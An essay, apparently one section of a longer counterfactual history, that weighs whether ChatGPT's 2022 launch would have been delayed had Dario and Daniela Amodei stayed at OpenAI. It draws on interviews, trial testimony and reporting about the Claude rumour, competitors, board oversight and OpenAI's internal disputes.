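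The guess also goes beyond the later reporting. If Reuters is right, OpenAI already had two chatbot projects when the rumour arrived, and Altman sped up work that was well advanced. So Claude probably did not give OpenAI the idea for ChatGPT, though it may well have affected the launch date. The commenter named no source for the leak. The claim may have come from gossip inside one of the companies, or from guessing which "rival companies" The New York Times had meant a month earlier.

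The first commenter replied that OpenAI could have felt pressure from Anthropic even though Anthropic had shown restraint. The reply ranked five courses of action by how much they speed up AI development, starting with the least:

1. Building nothing.
2. Building something and keeping it completely secret.
3. Building something that competitors learn about.
4. Building something and creating public excitement with demonstrations.
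5. Building something, creating excitement and releasing it to users and customers.

Anthropic wanted to keep Claude completely secret, but if the reports about the rumour are correct, its competitors knew about the chatbot. The ranking is less helpful for judging what would have happened had the Amodeis stayed, because the group would have gone on building models at OpenAI.

The first commenter also held OpenAI responsible for the excitement that followed ChatGPT, since Anthropic was keeping Claude private and nobody had forced OpenAI to launch. A third participant welcomed the distinctions but warned that an action can be very harmful even when worse ones were available. But even if OpenAI deserves all the responsibility for releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, it might still have waited until spring if Anthropic had not existed.

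Another commenter in the discussion argued that information about new models tends to get out, and that a competitor often needs to know only that something is possible in order to copy it. This helps explain why Anthropic could not easily have prevented the leak. OpenAI already had the model, the training method and most of the product, so it did not need stolen code or a technical secret. Its leaders only needed to believe that someone else was nearly ready, and a remark from one person who had seen Claude could have persuaded them.

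If the Amodeis had stayed but some of their colleagues had left and founded a company anyway, a rumour about those former colleagues could still have made OpenAI hurry. Even if the new company's chatbot had been weaker than Claude, OpenAI would not have known that. The full rivalry effect therefore depends on the whole group staying.

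## The view that ChatGPT would have launched at about the same time anyway

In interviews from 2023 to 2026, the people who built ChatGPT explained why they released it and said almost nothing about Anthropic. They wanted to learn from users and to get the public used to talking to an AI before GPT-4 arrived. They also thought the chatbot was no riskier than the models OpenAI already sold. If those reasons were enough, ChatGPT would have launched at about the same time had the Amodeis stayed. If OpenAI did need pressure from a competitor, Google or Meta might have provided it.

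### Learning from users

OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it wanted feedback from users to learn the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. Four staff members told MIT Technology Review much the same in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). John Schulman, who led the project, said that nobody can wait for a perfect system. Jan Leike, who ran the team working on how to make AI do what its users want, said that OpenAI liked to release each better model and test it. He thought the real safety problems were very hard to predict before people were using a system.

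Leike argued that caution was a reason to release early. He was a safety researcher who left for Anthropic in 2024, complaining that OpenAI had let safety slip behind "shiny products". But in March 2023 he defended the way OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Someone could therefore care a great deal about safety and still support the release.

The team also set a low standard for release. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that they did not see ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because developers had been using GPT-3.5 for months. According to Schulman, the team decided ChatGPT would be good enough if it was more truthful and safer than models already on the market. Their tests, which he called limited, suggested that it was slightly better on both. A standard that low would not have delayed the launch for long, whether or not the Amodeis had stayed.

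But part of the safety work came very late. Christina Kim, a researcher on the team, told The Verge (*Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*) that nobody had tested the system for security weaknesses before the final two-week sprint. The team spent much of the sprint trying to provoke the system into harmful behaviour, and could easily have spent longer on this without a deadline.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described the same eagerness for feedback on OpenAI's own podcast (OpenAI, 2025). The team left out features it expected users to want, including conversation history, to get feedback sooner. Someone can always ask whether two more weeks of training would improve the model, but the team was glad it had not waited, because it learned more from users than it would have from the extra training.

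### What the early testers did

Before the launch, the OpenAI team gave the chatbot to about 50 friends and relatives, according to The Verge, and Turley emailed each of them daily to ask how they were getting on. People remember the results differently. Liam Fedus, another researcher, recalled that about 10 per cent, or about five people, used it every day. Two of Kim's friends, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

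Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, remembers a larger group of about 200 testers, whom the company had to pay, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026. These may have been different people from the friends and relatives. Brockman thought that anyone close to the details could have seen signs of a successful product, but that it did not look successful from further away.

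Schulman and Fedus were more positive when they spoke to Heaven. Schulman said the testers had liked the product, and Fedus said the trial had given the team confidence. ChatGPT was famous by then, so they may have remembered the enthusiastic testers better than the bored ones. Brockman's version is more believable here because he was admitting he had misjudged the product.

A few people in the trial loved the chatbot, but most did not come back every day. A manager could have used these results to argue for a public release, for more work or for dropping the project. But a team that wanted feedback had a good reason to find more users after such a small and inconclusive trial.

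### The chatbot OpenAI had put aside

For part of 2022, OpenAI did not intend to release the chatbot. In *The inside story of ChatGPT*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2023) reported that the company almost killed the project. Brockman told him that testers had not known what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for professionals in particular fields, but it lacked the right data to train them. It finally released ChatGPT to the public, which Brockman called almost a "Hail Mary", a desperate last throw in American football.

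Forbes published a similar account in February 2023, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. In the autumn of 2022, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot to concentrate on specialised products. They changed their minds in November, after those products had failed to catch on inside the company and tools such as Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, had brought a burst of interest in AI. Brockman told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had been "that enamored" of the chatbot.

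Both articles quote Brockman, so they may not be independent, but Schulman's account is consistent with them. In May 2024 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that his team had worked on a chat assistant for most of 2022 and was considering a public release. He said that GPT-4 then finished training in August, and people at OpenAI "forgot about chat for a little while". The two articles also appeared within about three months of the launch, when OpenAI had less reason to play down Anthropic's importance than it did later.

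The shelving supports the case for no delay in one respect, because it gives OpenAI a reason unrelated to Anthropic to return to the chatbot in November. The expert chatbots failed for lack of data, and they would probably have failed even if the Amodeis had stayed. OpenAI would then have had an almost finished general chatbot and nothing better to release before GPT-4.

Stable Diffusion would also have existed in either case, because another company, Stability AI, released it. By the end of 2022, several competitors had produced image generators like OpenAI's DALL-E 2. OpenAI's leaders may have concluded that a company that limits a new technology to a small group of users soon loses the public's attention to one that doesn't. If so, they would have been inclined to release the chatbot widely whether or not Anthropic existed.

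In another respect, the shelving weakens this view. If OpenAI had put the chatbot aside only weeks earlier, its default was to wait, and something must have changed its mind. The failure of the expert chatbots explains why it returned to the general one, but not why it had to finish it in two weeks, over a national holiday. Stable Diffusion had been out since August, so it doesn't explain the sudden hurry either.

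### Why November

The wish for feedback has the same weakness. OpenAI already wanted to learn from users in June 2022 and would still have wanted to in February 2023, so this doesn't explain why it launched on 30 November. The wish makes a launch at some point very likely, but to show that there would have been no delay, we need a reason that applied specifically in November and would have applied without Anthropic.

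In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Altman confirmed that OpenAI had first planned to launch its chatbot with GPT-4. He and a few others began to worry that this would be too much at once, because people who had seen neither the chat interface nor a model as good as GPT-4 would feel that a machine had passed the Turing test. Altman therefore wanted to release the interface first, on the weaker GPT-3.5. OpenAI still expected to launch GPT-4 in January, so the GPT-3.5 version had to come out before the holidays.

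If Altman remembers this correctly, an early launch made sense for only a short time. OpenAI could release the preview by about the middle of December or wait until after the holidays, but by January GPT-4 would be nearly ready and a separate preview would have little purpose. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would then probably have launched within a couple of weeks of the actual date or waited for GPT-4. A two-week delay, to 14 December, would have made little difference.

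Other people at OpenAI have described reasons to launch before GPT-4. Brockman told Stratechery that he saw ChatGPT mainly as a way to test the systems that would serve GPT-4 to large numbers of people. On OpenAI's podcast, the team recalled that the approaching holidays acted as a "natural forcing function", a deadline that made people finish. Schulman did not discuss the launch date with Patel, but he said it would be safer for companies to keep releasing slightly better systems than to hold back and then release a much better one. ChatGPT fits that approach better than a first chatbot built on GPT-4 would have.

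Altman's explanation depends on GPT-4 being expected in January. Brockman mentions March, when it came out, though he may be remembering the actual release date rather than the plan. If OpenAI already expected GPT-4 in March, it could have tested its systems in January or February and would not have needed to launch before the holidays. Altman's memory of that autumn is also imperfect. He thought OpenAI made the decision to launch shortly after Thanksgiving, which fell on 24 November, but the team had already given up its Thanksgiving plans to get the chatbot ready.

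A deadline before the holidays also explains why OpenAI launched at the end of November better than it explains why OpenAI decided to launch that year. Most of Altman's colleagues would have been content to miss the deadline, because they did not want to release GPT-3.5 as a chatbot. They were used to GPT-4 and thought the older model would impress nobody.

Kahn also raised the possibility that OpenAI chose the date because it was raising a large amount of money, but the company told him the timing was a coincidence. If fundraising did influence the date, the launch had a cause unconnected with Anthropic, but nobody who took part has said that it did. OpenAI also expected a small audience, so it probably wasn't relying on ChatGPT to impress investors.

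### Who made the decision

The participants agree that there was an argument over when to launch, but they give different accounts of who settled it. Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman cast the deciding vote. Schulman and Altman pushed for an early release and believed that people should have access to AI quickly. Others wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already more capable, or at least to launch something more polished.

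Altman says he made the decision to launch. He told Stratechery that some people wanted to launch and most did not, until "finally I just said, 'Let's do it'". He had made the point more strongly to Bloomberg a few months earlier. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, quotes him recalling that his staff called it a bad decision and said the product was not ready. Altman added that he rarely imposes a decision this way.

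The two versions can both be true, since Schulman and Altman wanted the same thing. OpenAI's board had no part in the decision, because nobody had told it about the launch in advance. There was probably no single moment of decision. The show notes to *Inside ChatGPT*, Rachitsky's August 2025 podcast interview with Turley, say OpenAI decided to ship ten days before the launch, which would be about 20 November. The Verge's figure of two weeks would put the decision at about 16 November.

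Some doubts lasted until the night before the launch. Chen and Turley said on OpenAI's podcast that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions that night and found only about five of the answers acceptable. They remember there still being a real choice at that point about whether to go ahead.

If Altman did overrule most of his staff, we need to know why, because he seldom did so. He says he saw something in the product that others had missed. He had seen developers chatting with OpenAI's models for fun on a page meant for testing them, and he knew that young people spend much of their time texting.

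That answer flatters him, and he gave it after the product had succeeded. He must also have believed it for some time, since developers had been chatting with the models long before November. The resistance he describes weakens the view that the launch would have happened anyway. If most of the company wanted to wait and the chief executive rarely overruled people, an early launch was far from certain, and alarming news could have delayed it.

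### Whether these accounts contradict the rumour

None of these people denies that OpenAI had heard about Anthropic's chatbot. They give other reasons for the launch, and a company can have several reasons at once. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an extract from an article on the third anniversary, reports that Altman went ahead because he hoped to beat a competitor to market and because he wanted to see how ordinary people would use the technology. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which describes the rumour in the most detail, suggests only that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry, so it could still have come just a little later.

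On the plan to launch with GPT-4, Altman's account even supports the unnamed sources. They differ over why OpenAI dropped it.

Many of the people interviewed may not have known the full reason for the launch. A researcher whose manager asks for a finished product in two weeks does not need to be told what a competitor is doing, and might remember the launch as the natural end of a year's work. Fedus, Kim and Turley are good sources on the state of the product and the arguments within the team, but less reliable on what Altman had heard.

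Altman and Brockman were in a better position to know, but they also had more reason to leave a rival out of their accounts. OpenAI took part in nearly all of these interviews as a company and produced one of them itself. It looks thoughtful when it says it released a product to learn from the public. Saying that it rushed out an unfinished product for fear of a competitor would make it look careless and give Anthropic some of the credit for ChatGPT. By the time Brockman spoke to Stratechery in September 2026, the two companies were competing for investors as well as customers.

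People at OpenAI would therefore probably not have mentioned Anthropic whether or not the rumour affected the launch, so their silence is very weak evidence either way. The reasons they did give deserve more weight. The fear that GPT-4 and a chat interface would be too much at once is specific and would have been odd to invent. They also admitted embarrassing facts, such as having to pay testers and expecting a flop. Most likely, Altman and Schulman already wanted an early launch, and news of a competitor helped them get one.

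### Other companies that could have alarmed OpenAI

If the Amodeis had stayed, OpenAI would still have had competitors. The first newspaper report of the changed plan mentioned "rival companies" in the plural, and at least five other chatbots or similar systems were public or known to researchers by the autumn of 2022. But the launch would have stayed on schedule only if one of these systems had worried OpenAI as much as Claude reportedly did, and at about the same time.

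Meta, the owner of Facebook, put a chatbot on a public web page in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT, and gave away the code. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a model about as large as GPT-3 that could search the web and remember earlier conversations. Nobody who has described ChatGPT's launch mentions Meta's chatbot as a reason to hurry. OpenAI evidently did not mind being second to release a chatbot, though a good one from people it took seriously would have worried it.

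Meta's next attempt, in the same week that OpenAI was deciding, was Galactica, a language model for scientists trained on material that included 48 million papers. Meta released it on 15 November and suspended it amid reports that it produced racist and false material, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems*. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* dates the withdrawal to 17 November, after three days online.

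The people who worked on ChatGPT remember Galactica as a reason to wait, although it could also have worried OpenAI as a sign that a very large company was now releasing such models to the public. They told The Verge that Galactica's failure added to their concerns, and that some of them wanted a more polished product after watching other companies' chatbots go wrong. OpenAI had also shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no interest. Launching too early therefore looked risky, and the likely reward looked small. OpenAI still launched ChatGPT less than two weeks after Galactica came down, so the pressure or enthusiasm for launching must have been strong.

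Google was the more serious competitor. It had announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. In August 2022 it began letting small groups try a restricted version in an app. Schulman told Patel that LaMDA was very good at chat, but that the published examples seemed meant for fun, with the model playing a character, rather than for practical work such as improving code. Google had the money, researchers and users to overtake OpenAI quickly if it chose to.

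Google showed little sign of wanting to release a chatbot. It reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT succeeded, and did not open its own chatbot, Bard, to the public until March 2023. Accurate news from inside Google in November 2022 would probably have reassured OpenAI. But the rumour about Anthropic seems to have been wrong about the launch date, and a rumour about Google could have been wrong in the same way.

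DeepMind, an AI laboratory with the same parent company as Google, had the system most like ChatGPT. In September 2022 it published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback that could look up evidence for its answers, but it did not release it. A rumour that DeepMind was about to release Sparrow would have raised an old fear at OpenAI. Kahn writes that Altman, Elon Musk and others met in 2015 to discuss the new laboratory that became OpenAI because they worried that Google would control advanced AI through DeepMind.

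Character.AI, a start-up founded by two engineers who had worked on LaMDA, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. It let people talk to imitations of celebrities and to invented characters. Like Anthropic, the company was founded by respected researchers, but it was selling entertainment and had already launched. If it was going to alarm OpenAI, it should have done so in September, but OpenAI was putting its own chatbot aside at about that time.

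A competitor could also have come from among OpenAI's own customers. Schulman told Patel that an outside developer could have got "decently close" to ChatGPT by adding a chat interface to an instruction-following model that OpenAI released shortly before ChatGPT. The result would have been less truthful and less accurate about its own limits. But anyone with API access could have tried, and a popular version would have embarrassed OpenAI, because another company would have got the attention for a product built on OpenAI's model.

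Google and DeepMind are the only companies on this list that could plausibly have caused an equal rush, because they had strong models they had not yet fully released. Meta and Character.AI had already shown what they had, and OpenAI had not hurried in response. A small developer could have caused a similar rush only after its product became popular, since OpenAI had no reason to fear an unknown company.

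A rumour about another competitor would have prevented any delay only if it had reached OpenAI within days of the one that OpenAI actually heard. Suppose, for illustration, that in each month from mid-November to mid-February there was a 15 per cent chance of a rumour about Google or DeepMind strong enough to make OpenAI hurry. The chance of at least one such rumour over the three months would be about 39 per cent. But a rumour that arrived in January and set off another two-week sprint would have led to a launch in late January or February, roughly two months after the actual launch on 30 November.

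## Whether the Amodeis could have stopped a release

Altman launched ChatGPT against the wishes of most of his colleagues, so two more executives who wanted to wait would not necessarily have changed the date. The Amodeis would have had to turn an objection into a delay, and their record of doing that at OpenAI is mixed. They could hold back work they controlled, but in 2020 Altman released GPT-3 as a product despite objections from the people around Dario.

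### The dispute over the GPT-3 API

According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, Dario argued in 2019 that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, and Altman agreed. He reasoned that a bigger lead over competitors would give OpenAI time to make the model safer. To get that lead, Dario proposed training GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot.

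The researchers held GPT-3 back while they controlled it. For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI laboratories share their work, Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff and gave them pseudonyms. One of them, "Cameron", recalled that the team had delayed its GPT-3 paper because of worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The delay lasted only months, which Cameron thought hardly counted, and even that was stressful because another laboratory could have published first. The team also deliberately made the paper dull, and OpenAI released it in May 2020 without a blog post.

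Meanwhile, other people at OpenAI were turning the model into a product. The API began in about January 2020 as an internal tool that let employees experiment with GPT-3, and some of them soon noticed that it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron told Shevlane that showing the company could make money helped its relationship with Microsoft. But a product needs publicity, which the researchers had been trying to avoid. OpenAI opened the API to its first customers in June. Those customers began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and worldwide searches for "GPT-3" peaked for the year in late July, almost two months after the paper came out.

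Hao writes that Altman let dissenters believe they had a real say over the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 until it was too late to change course. Several of them, including Dario, took their concerns about his behaviour to individual board members. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the same book, she adds that Dario thought Altman told people whatever would get them to agree, and found this alarming in someone developing such a powerful technology. Despite the complaints, OpenAI kept selling access to GPT-3 and licensed the model to Microsoft in September. The group left at the end of the year.

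Some of this probably comes from people who left with Dario, since Hao quotes one of them, and they had reason to describe Altman harshly. When Shevlane wrote in early 2022, they had not criticised OpenAI in public, and outsiders were only guessing that the API had driven them away. But nobody disputes the order of events, and OpenAI started selling GPT-3 within weeks of publishing a paper designed to attract little notice.

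The people who worried about GPT-3 got some of what they wanted. Shevlane argues that the API's rules and monitoring gave OpenAI much more control over misuse than releasing the model itself would have. The API was therefore a reasonable compromise for anyone who mainly feared misuse, but a defeat for anyone who feared that publicity would lead other companies to build similar models. ChatGPT would have divided the safety staff in the same way, because OpenAI kept control of the model but offered it to a much larger audience.

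In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months because it feared that people would misuse the full version. GPT-2 was easier to hold back than ChatGPT because it was research that OpenAI was not trying to sell. By November 2022, OpenAI had paying customers and a large investor. It already sold access to models much like the one behind ChatGPT, so withholding the chatbot would not have stopped people from using the technology.

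The API dispute is the closest precedent for an argument over ChatGPT, and it suggests that the Amodeis would have lost. They would also have had less time to organise opposition in 2022. The API took about five months to go from an internal tool to a product, while OpenAI prepared ChatGPT for launch in about two weeks.

### Who knew about the launch

Altman and Schulman argued with their colleagues at OpenAI over an early launch. The outside board members, whose job was to oversee Altman, took no part because nobody had told them.

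In a May 2024 podcast, Helen Toner, who had joined the board in late 2021, first described publicly how the board found out about the launch: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She thought this was typical of Altman, who in her view had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it.

Toner repeated the claim in testimony that a jury heard in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner had seen screenshots of ChatGPT on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified on the same day that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" that something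 so big had happened without any communication. It was the first concern about Altman that Zilis had raised inside the company.

Reports of Toner's testimony differ slightly. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quoting Business Insider, reports that she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Local News Matters links her remark about not being informed to "ChatGPT-4" instead of the original ChatGPT. This is probably a mix-up, because Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) agrees with The Verge. Altman did not tell her in any of these versions.

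Both witnesses could have been biased. Toner had voted to fire Altman, and Zilis has four children with Musk. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that Zilis's answers in court differed from her earlier ones. But Toner and Zilis agree on the main point, and two of OpenAI's new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, did not contradict it when they replied to Toner in The Economist in May 2024. According to Business Insider, they wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that it ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months.

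Their reply offers a reason why nobody thought to tell the board, and it fits the low expectations OpenAI's staff had for ChatGPT. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman more generally whether he had misled people in business, and Altman replied, "I do not think so", according to DW.

Zilis's phrase "the entire board" cannot include everyone on it, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors as well as executives. Sutskever was testing the chatbot the night before the launch and had doubts about its answers, but if he mentioned the launch to any of the outside directors, Toner did not hear about it. An executive who knew about a launch and disliked it would not necessarily have involved the board.

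The outside directors never had the chance to object before the launch, so the board's failure to stop it does not show that the Amodeis could not have. As Zilis described it, the directors' complaint was also about Altman's silence. She did not say that they would have voted to hold ChatGPT back, and they might well have let it go ahead if they had heard Taylor and Summers' argument at the time.

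### What the Amodeis could have done

In their old jobs, the Amodeis would almost certainly have known about the launch in advance. They would have had about two weeks to object, or longer if they had followed Schulman's project over the summer.

They could also have told the board. Dario had already spoken to individual directors about Altman, and Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had been an outside director while she worked at OpenAI. If Karnofsky had still been on the board in November 2022, he could have heard about ChatGPT from her.

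Going to the board had caused trouble before, however. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reported that in early 2020 Altman accused the siblings of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback. The Amodeis denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, but when Daniela called her into the room, the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having made the accusation, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

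Hagey and Jin also reported that Altman visited Dario at home in late 2020 to try to persuade him to stay. Dario was unwilling to keep working with Brockman, and he would stay only if he answered to the board instead of to Altman. In the main version of the counterfactual, the siblings gain no new powers, so Dario must have dropped his demand to answer to the board. If Altman had agreed to it, the directors would have had a regular source of information inside the company. They could at least have asked for a delay, although Altman might still have persuaded them that a research preview did not need one.

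The siblings had also won a dispute with Altman and Brockman over staff. After the researcher Alec Radford had done the early work on OpenAI's GPT models, Brockman wanted to join the language project, which Daniela was leading with Radford. Dario did not want him there. Altman supported Brockman, but Daniela offered to step down as head of the project if Brockman joined. Altman asked her to stay, and he and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

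That dispute was about who could work on the siblings' own project, whereas ChatGPT was Schulman's project. Still, Dario would have had some control over the people Schulman needed. OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research when Dario left, so if he had stayed, many of those researchers would probably have worked under him. He could have insisted that they were needed on GPT-4. Most of Altman's colleagues already preferred to wait for GPT-4, and an argument about staff might have persuaded people who did not share Dario's fears about safety. But Schulman was a co-founder and could have appealed to Altman.

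Dario had also given a promise that would have made objecting awkward. When Dario became vice president of research in 2019, Altman told the board by email that he had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". That would have covered a chatbot that Schulman believed in and Dario did not. The truce did not last long, but Altman could have reminded Dario of the promise.

Daniela could have slowed the launch by insisting on procedure. In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another, and Brockman accused her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. His review may have been unfair, and she rebutted it point by point, but it suggests that her colleagues found her procedures hard to get around. Nobody had tested ChatGPT for security weaknesses before the final sprint, so the head of safety could reasonably have asked for several more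 weeks.

A request like that could have delayed the launch for much longer than she had asked. Altman remembers wanting ChatGPT out before the holidays because he expected GPT-4 in January. A five-week review that began in mid-November would have ended just before Christmas. OpenAI would then have had little reason to launch a separate chatbot on the older model, and might have held the first public version until GPT-4 was ready.

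OpenAI's formal safety reviews would have been less useful to her. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release, but Toner testified that its procedures only gradually became "less slapdash". Toner had also learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, describes another failure.

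In winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that the reviewers had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later found out that they had approved only one. As head of safety, Daniela would probably have known the right number and could have corrected him. But the review would not have given her a veto, because the chief executive could misreport its results and Microsoft could skip it.

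Even if the Amodeis had persuaded Altman to promise to wait, he might not have kept his word. Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that Murati testified he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Dario's group had made a similar complaint in 2020, and Murati had no part in founding Anthropic. But Robertson and colleagues reported her saying that after his return in 2023, Altman delayed controversial decisions or never made them. If he did the same in 2022, a serious dispute among his executives could have delayed the launch even if neither side won.

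The Amodeis' last resort would have been to threaten to resign with their colleagues. Such a threat worked at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then took him back after most of the staff threatened to leave. But Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, and the Amodeis could have counted on perhaps a dozen people. When about that many left in 2020, OpenAI carried on without them.

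Losing them in November 2022 would have hurt OpenAI more, because GPT-4 was unfinished and the company was raising money. Altman might have delayed a minor product by a few weeks to keep them. But he would have had to believe that they would leave over a free trial of a model that customers could already use, and it is hard to imagine them doing so. If they had threatened to leave at all, it would more likely have been over GPT-4.

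### GPT-4's months of testing

Even without the Amodeis, OpenAI waited about seven months after training GPT-4 to release it to the public, so a delay of similar length for ChatGPT would not have been unusual for the company.

OpenAI let at least one customer try GPT-4 during those months. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, a customer whose company was Waymark recalls getting access in August 2022. OpenAI called it a private preview and encouraged him to look for new features and products as well as try his existing uses, so the wait was partly a commercial trial. Some of it may also have been an ordinary delay, since Altman remembers expecting to launch in January.

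GPT-4's delay can support either side of the argument. It shows that Altman would accept a long wait for a model he considered new and powerful, so the Amodeis would not have faced someone who always released products as soon as he could. But it also suggests that OpenAI's leaders had already decided that GPT-4 needed caution and ChatGPT did not. The Amodeis would have had to convince them that a chatbot built on an older model deserved similar treatment.

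They could have proposed the same kind of private preview for ChatGPT. OpenAI had customers who were used to testing its models, and it would have learned more from a trial with them than from one with friends and relatives. A preview would not have satisfied colleagues who wanted to learn from the general public, but it would have been a smaller request than shelving the product.

The siblings would have had the most influence if OpenAI had kept to its plan to launch its first chatbot with GPT-4. They would have been objecting to the release of a new model that the company was already testing carefully, and Dario would have led much of the research on it. If they had won another month or two of testing, OpenAI's first public chatbot would have appeared in April or May 2023. So they might have had little effect on a November launch but lengthened a delay that came from waiting for GPT-4.

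### Whether they would have objected to this release

All of this assumes that the Amodeis would have wanted to stop ChatGPT. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude suggests that they would have, but Claude was a new model that nobody outside the company could use, while developers had been using models from the GPT-3.5 family since March 2022. If those models could help someone write spam or dangerous instructions, OpenAI had been running that risk for months. A free chat page would have increased the risk without adding a new one.

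The Amodeis would therefore have had to object mainly on the grounds of publicity and competition. People in AI safety call the concern about competition acceleration risk, which *Gods and Demons* defines as the risk of setting off a competition that makes AI advance dangerously fast. Hao describes Dario's own position as speeding up the development of AI while holding back its adoption. On that view, ChatGPT was close to the worst kind of release, because it spread the technology widely while doing little to advance it.

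Dario already held a version of this view before he joined OpenAI. In early 2016, according to the Journal, he and Karnofsky debated with Brockman how much to tell the public about AI. Brockman thought AI's makers should inform all 300 million Americans about what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky doubted that broadcasting the most optimistic predictions was wise, and Dario thought the government should hear first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman later saw the conversation as an early sign of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

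GPT-3 had then given Dario a practical reason to worry. Hao writes that the API's launch led Google researchers to look for ways to build very large models of their own, and helped persuade DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Dario could have used this to argue that letting people easily try a model alarms competitors more than publishing a technical paper does, even if the model is not new.

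Dario Amodei was not always cautious about competition, though. He had pushed for GPT-3 to be as large as possible when some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, and his group published its findings on how language models improve with more data and computing power. Both helped other companies see what to build next. In 2022 he might have accepted ChatGPT's release to stay ahead, as he had accepted the risks of building GPT-3.

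Dario would also have had to expect ChatGPT to attract attention, and almost nobody at OpenAI did. The excitement over GPT-3 in 2020 might have made him expect more, but it was mostly among people who followed technology and did not set off the kind of race that came later. If he shared his colleagues' low expectations, he might have asked for some more testing, lost the argument and gone back to work on GPT-4.

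## Whether OpenAI would have had a chatbot sooner with the team intact

The restraint and rivalry effects both point to a later launch, but the retained-team effect points to an earlier one. The people who left with the Amodeis had done much of the work behind GPT-3. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have had a good chatbot well before November 2022.

### What the group had built before it left

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how steadily a language model's predictions improve with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned). The four named here went on to found Anthropic with others. Brown was also the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Ben Mann, another Anthropic founder, was the second.

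The group also helped develop RLHF. Dario and Brown co-wrote a 2017 paper on training programs with human preferences. John Schulman told UC Berkeley's Kara Manke that this was the first work resembling what OpenAI later did with ChatGPT. The work came from OpenAI's safety team, which wanted models to do what people intend and began with Atari games and simulated robots. Schulman began using the approach only after GPT-3 had been trained.

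In a 2025 essay, a critic of Anthropic argued that this record makes Dario's circle largely responsible for ChatGPT. The critic cited Dario's push to make GPT-3 as large as possible and how little other companies were doing. Google's leaders refused to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and investors elsewhere were not paying for anything similar. The critic guessed that OpenAI had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Dario's circle had removed most of the obstacles. The critic admitted that the essay was not a balanced analysis and that others, including Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford, had helped lead the work.

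An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong, but had no time to give details, so it is unclear which ones. The employee also considered Karen Hao, whose book the critic quoted at length, an unreliable source on Anthropic. These objections do little to weaken the claims that matter most here, because anyone can check who wrote the papers, and Hao's passages about GPT-3 concern OpenAI, not Anthropic. The guess about "a few years" is much weaker because it depends on what several other companies would have done.

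Even if the critic is right, the argument is mostly about work the group had finished by December 2020. OpenAI kept GPT-3, the scaling laws and RLHF when the group left, so it had them either way. It lost the work these people would have done there in 2021 and 2022, and the best guide to that is what they did at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's first assistants

Within a year of leaving, the group had a general assistant that people could chat with. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021) described models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest was less than a third the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

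Their simplest method needed no further training. Two members of the team wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a polite, helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before each new conversation. The model continued the text in the same style, so it behaved like the assistant in the examples. None of the examples showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour.

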